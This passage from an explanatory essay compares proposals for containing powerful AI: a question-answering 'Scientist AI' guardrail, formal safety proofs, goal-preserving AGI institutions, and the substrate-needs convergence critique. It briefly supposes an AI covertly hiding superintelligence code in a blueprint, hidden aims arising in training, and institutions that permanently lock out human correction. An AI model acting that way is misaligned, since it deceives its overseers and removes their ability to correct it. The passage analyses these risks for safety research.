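or about 3.1 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would have estimated 0.1 percent and let it through.

If the design works, the AI has no aims of its own, so nobody has to restrain it from pursuing them. That would remove some of the traps in Yudkowsky's list. For example, he imagines an AI that designs nanomachines and hides the code for a new superintelligence in the blueprint. An AI without aims wouldn't hide such code deliberately, although its blueprint could still be dangerous by accident.

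Yudkowsky would question whether training produces an AI without aims. He argues in point 32 that a system trained only to imitate human writing probably can't become powerful unless it contains "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". A system that explains the writing might also need these inner intelligences, and they might have goals. Bengio and colleagues answer that their system has a well-defined target, the correct probability given the data, and that more computing power should bring it closer to that target. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden aims than in an AI trained to please people or win rewards. It is less reassuring for questions about events that have never happened, such as the release of world-changing nanomachines, because nobody could compare the system's answers with the results.

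People would also have to keep a question-answering AI from being made into an agent. A user could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, have a program carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The combined system would pursue the goal even though the AI only answered questions. Companies would have a strong reason to build such systems, since customers will pay more for an AI that does the work than for one that describes it.

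The guardrail could allow a pivotal act only if it put the probability of disaster extremely low. If the act involves 10,000 decisions and the total chance of disaster has to stay below about 1 percent, each decision can carry a risk of only about one in a million. The guardrail would then have to block an action if it assigned a probability of even four in a million to a theory that predicted a 30 percent chance of disaster. A well-calibrated guardrail could hardly rule out every such theory about untested nanomachines, so it would probably block the act. Blocking the act is safe in itself but leaves the rivals free to continue.

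In June 2025 Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. The Guardian's *AI pioneer announces non-profit to develop 'honest' artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that it had about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, and planned to begin with open-source models. It first aimed to show that the method works, so that governments or companies would pay for larger versions. Bengio said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Anyone who wanted to use a Scientist AI to monitor a pivotal AGI would therefore first need one of about the same ability.

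### An AI with a mathematical proof of safety

A proof can establish that something never happens, which no number of successful tests can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers might use proofs in a framework with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

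For a water tank, for example, the world model could be that at most 5 litres flow in each hour, and the specification could be that the level must never exceed 100 litres. The controller would then open a drain that removes 6 litres an hour whenever the level is above 90 litres.

Suppose the tank starts at or below 90 litres. The level can reach at most 95 after an hour. Above 90, the drain is open, so the level falls by at least 1 litre an hour. It can therefore never exceed 95 litres, and the controller meets the specification. Nobody needs to watch the tank, and the proof covers every pattern of inflow up to 5 litres an hour, including patterns no engineer has tested.

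Now suppose somebody connects a new pipe and the inflow rises to 8 litres an hour. Starting from 90, the level can reach 98 after one hour, 100 after two and 102 after three. The proof is still correct, but only for a tank with a smaller inflow. Somebody has to notice the new pipe, change the world model and find a new proof or a better controller.

For a pivotal AGI, the world model would have to cover much more than a tank. It might need to describe how nanomachines behave in soil and in human bodies, how they fail, and how governments react when their computers stop working. The AGI would also change the world that the model describes. If the model has a 1 percent chance of becoming seriously wrong each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 69 years. But people would have to update the model every week if the AGI's actions make it wrong within a week.

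The specification can be wrong even if the model is perfect. For example, a controller specified only to keep a water tank from overflowing could drain the tank and leave people without water. A specification for a pivotal AGI would need a mathematical definition of harm that didn't allow similar solutions. Writing one would involve some of the same difficulties as telling a sovereign what people want, though developers could try to rule out only the worst outcomes.

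In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can produce strong proofs about the dangers AI poses in the physical world. He also argues that people couldn't trust such a proof without intensive physical inspections to confirm that the real machinery matched the description. In the example, an inspector would have to check that the drain removes 6 litres.

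Supporters of proofs can reply that a model can allow for a wide range of possibilities without having to predict everything. If the designers had assumed an inflow of up to 8 litres and fitted a drain that removes 9, their proof would have held even with the new pipe. Designers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and automatically hand control to a simpler system if the two disagree, provided the task is safe to interrupt. Wider margins make updates less frequent, but they also rule out more actions, some of which a pivotal act may need.

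The proposal reduces how much people have to trust a powerful AI. A strong AI could write both the controller and the proof, and a small, well-understood program could check the proof line by line, even if the AI was trying to deceive people. People would still have to make sure the model and the specification were right, which may be most of the difficulty.

A system with a safety proof can be passively safe in the engineers' sense, since it doesn't need anyone to act at the moment of danger. Updating its world model counts as maintenance, but if the world changes so fast that people have to update the model continuously, the system depends on them almost as much as a leaking tank that somebody has to refill every hour. If the AI makes the updates itself, people no longer have to, but the developers then need some assurance that the updates are correct.

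### Institutions that preserve their own goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the longest-lasting design, an institution run by AGIs that keeps pursuing the same goals. Assuming that people can align AGIs with chosen goals, they conclude that such an institution could probably last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are describing what technology would allow, and the same methods could preserve bad goals, such as a tyrant's.

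Human institutions change because their leaders die, their successors read the old rules differently, and outsiders overthrow them. An AGI doesn't have to age, and its owners can store its complete mind as data, including its goals in full detail, and restart it later. If an institution run by AGIs faces a question its founders never considered, it can restart an early copy and ask it. It can also reset its AGI workers to their original state before experience changes their goals.

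The argument depends on error correction, which already protects ordinary computer files. Suppose that each stored bit of data has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and restores them every year to whatever value the majority show, it loses the bit only if at least two copies flip. The chance of that is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.0003,

where p is 0.01. This is about 0.03 percent a year. With 21 copies, at least 11 have to flip in the same year, and the chance falls to about 3 in 100 million billion. Even over a trillion years, the institution would have only about one chance in 30,000 of losing that bit. Storing more data requires more copies, but not many more, because each extra pair makes an error far less likely.

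An institution like this would do its own upkeep and checks. If it could also defeat every rival, it could stop anyone from rebuilding a lethal AGI, providing the permanent enforcement that a task-based AGI lacks. Humans would have no further role once the founders had chosen the goals. If the founders chose badly, later generations couldn't correct the mistake. The founders could include a rule that lets people change the goals, but then the institution might not keep the original ones.

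Majority voting protects copies against independent faults. If one flaw affects every copy, the majority is wrong and the correction spreads the error. If such a shared failure has a one in a million chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one over a million years is about 63 percent, whether the institution has three copies or three million. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting a billion years, the institution must keep the yearly risk from all causes below about 0.7 in a billion. No engineer has tested a sufficiently complicated system for long enough to support such a figure.

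Storing a goal perfectly also doesn't settle what it means in a new situation. An institution told to protect human beings may have to decide whether uploaded minds count. The early copy can give its opinion, but somebody first has to explain a million years of history, and corrupt staff could choose what to leave out. The institution could reduce that risk by waking many copies separately and giving each a different account. It would still be relying on the founders' judgement in circumstances they couldn't have imagined.

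### Whether an AGI could control its side effects forever

Some critics think that even an AGI with perfectly stable goals would eventually lose control of its effects on the world. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, starts from the fact that machines wear out. An AGI that maintains itself has to make replacement parts, so it needs mines, chemical works and chip factories. The AGI can't measure all the side effects of this machinery. Parts whose side effects happen to help them survive or multiply will become more common, whatever the AGI intends.

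The critics add that hardware and people need different surroundings. Chips can work over a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies. If the machinery slowly changes the planet into one that suits the hardware, people will die even though no part of the AGI has the goal of killing them. One proponent estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

One answer is that an intelligent, aligned AGI would see the danger and act to prevent it. It could design a successor with enough error correction to remain almost free of corruption until the end of the universe. Critics reply that error correction at one level doesn't catch mistakes at another. For example, a computer can store every bit of a program correctly even if running that program has harmful effects. They also argue that monitoring a part takes time and requires more machinery than the part itself contains,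 and that small effects can grow large before anyone corrects them.

An AGI wouldn't need to track everything it causes to be safe, though the critics are probably right that none could. The EBR-II reactor kept its power within limits without tracking individual neutrons, because its feedback acted on the total. Similarly, an AGI could measure the temperature and composition of the air and close factories when either began to drift, without knowing which part of which machine was responsible.

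Correction can also outpace selection. Suppose a harmful variant makes up a billionth of the AGI's machinery and grows 5 percent a year faster than the rest. Without correction, it would equal all the rest in about 425 years. But if inspections removed 6 percent of it every year, it would shrink relative to the rest, since 1.05 × 0.94 is about 0.99. The AGI could miss some cases as long as it removed the variant faster than it spread.

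That calculation assumes the AGI can recognise the variant or notice its effects. Over millions of years, it might meet variants it couldn't recognise, and one of those could be enough. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt promises of indefinite safety, but it doesn't show that extinction is unavoidable. It also matters much less for a pivotal act that only has to protect people for a few decades while they carry out a second plan. Even the estimate of less than 500 years may leave time for that.

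The table compares the protection each design would give if it worked as intended.

| Design | Against which hazard | For how long | Remaining human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Wrong aims in the AI itself, and rival AGIs | Indefinitely, if its developers specified its aims correctly | None after launch |
| Task-based AGI | An AGI that continues to act or gain power after its job | Permanently once it has shut down, but rivals may rebuild within months or years | Users choose the task, then enforce a ban or complete a second plan |
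| Scientist AI | An AI acting on aims of its own | As long as it has no aims and nobody makes it part of an agent | People ask questions, judge the answers and act on them |
| AI with a safety proof | The harms named in its specification | As long as the world model is accurate enough | People write the specification, inspect the machinery and update the model |
| Goal-preserving institution | Changes in its goals, and rival AGIs | Possibly millions of years or more, though critics dispute this | None after its founding, unless its goals give people a say |
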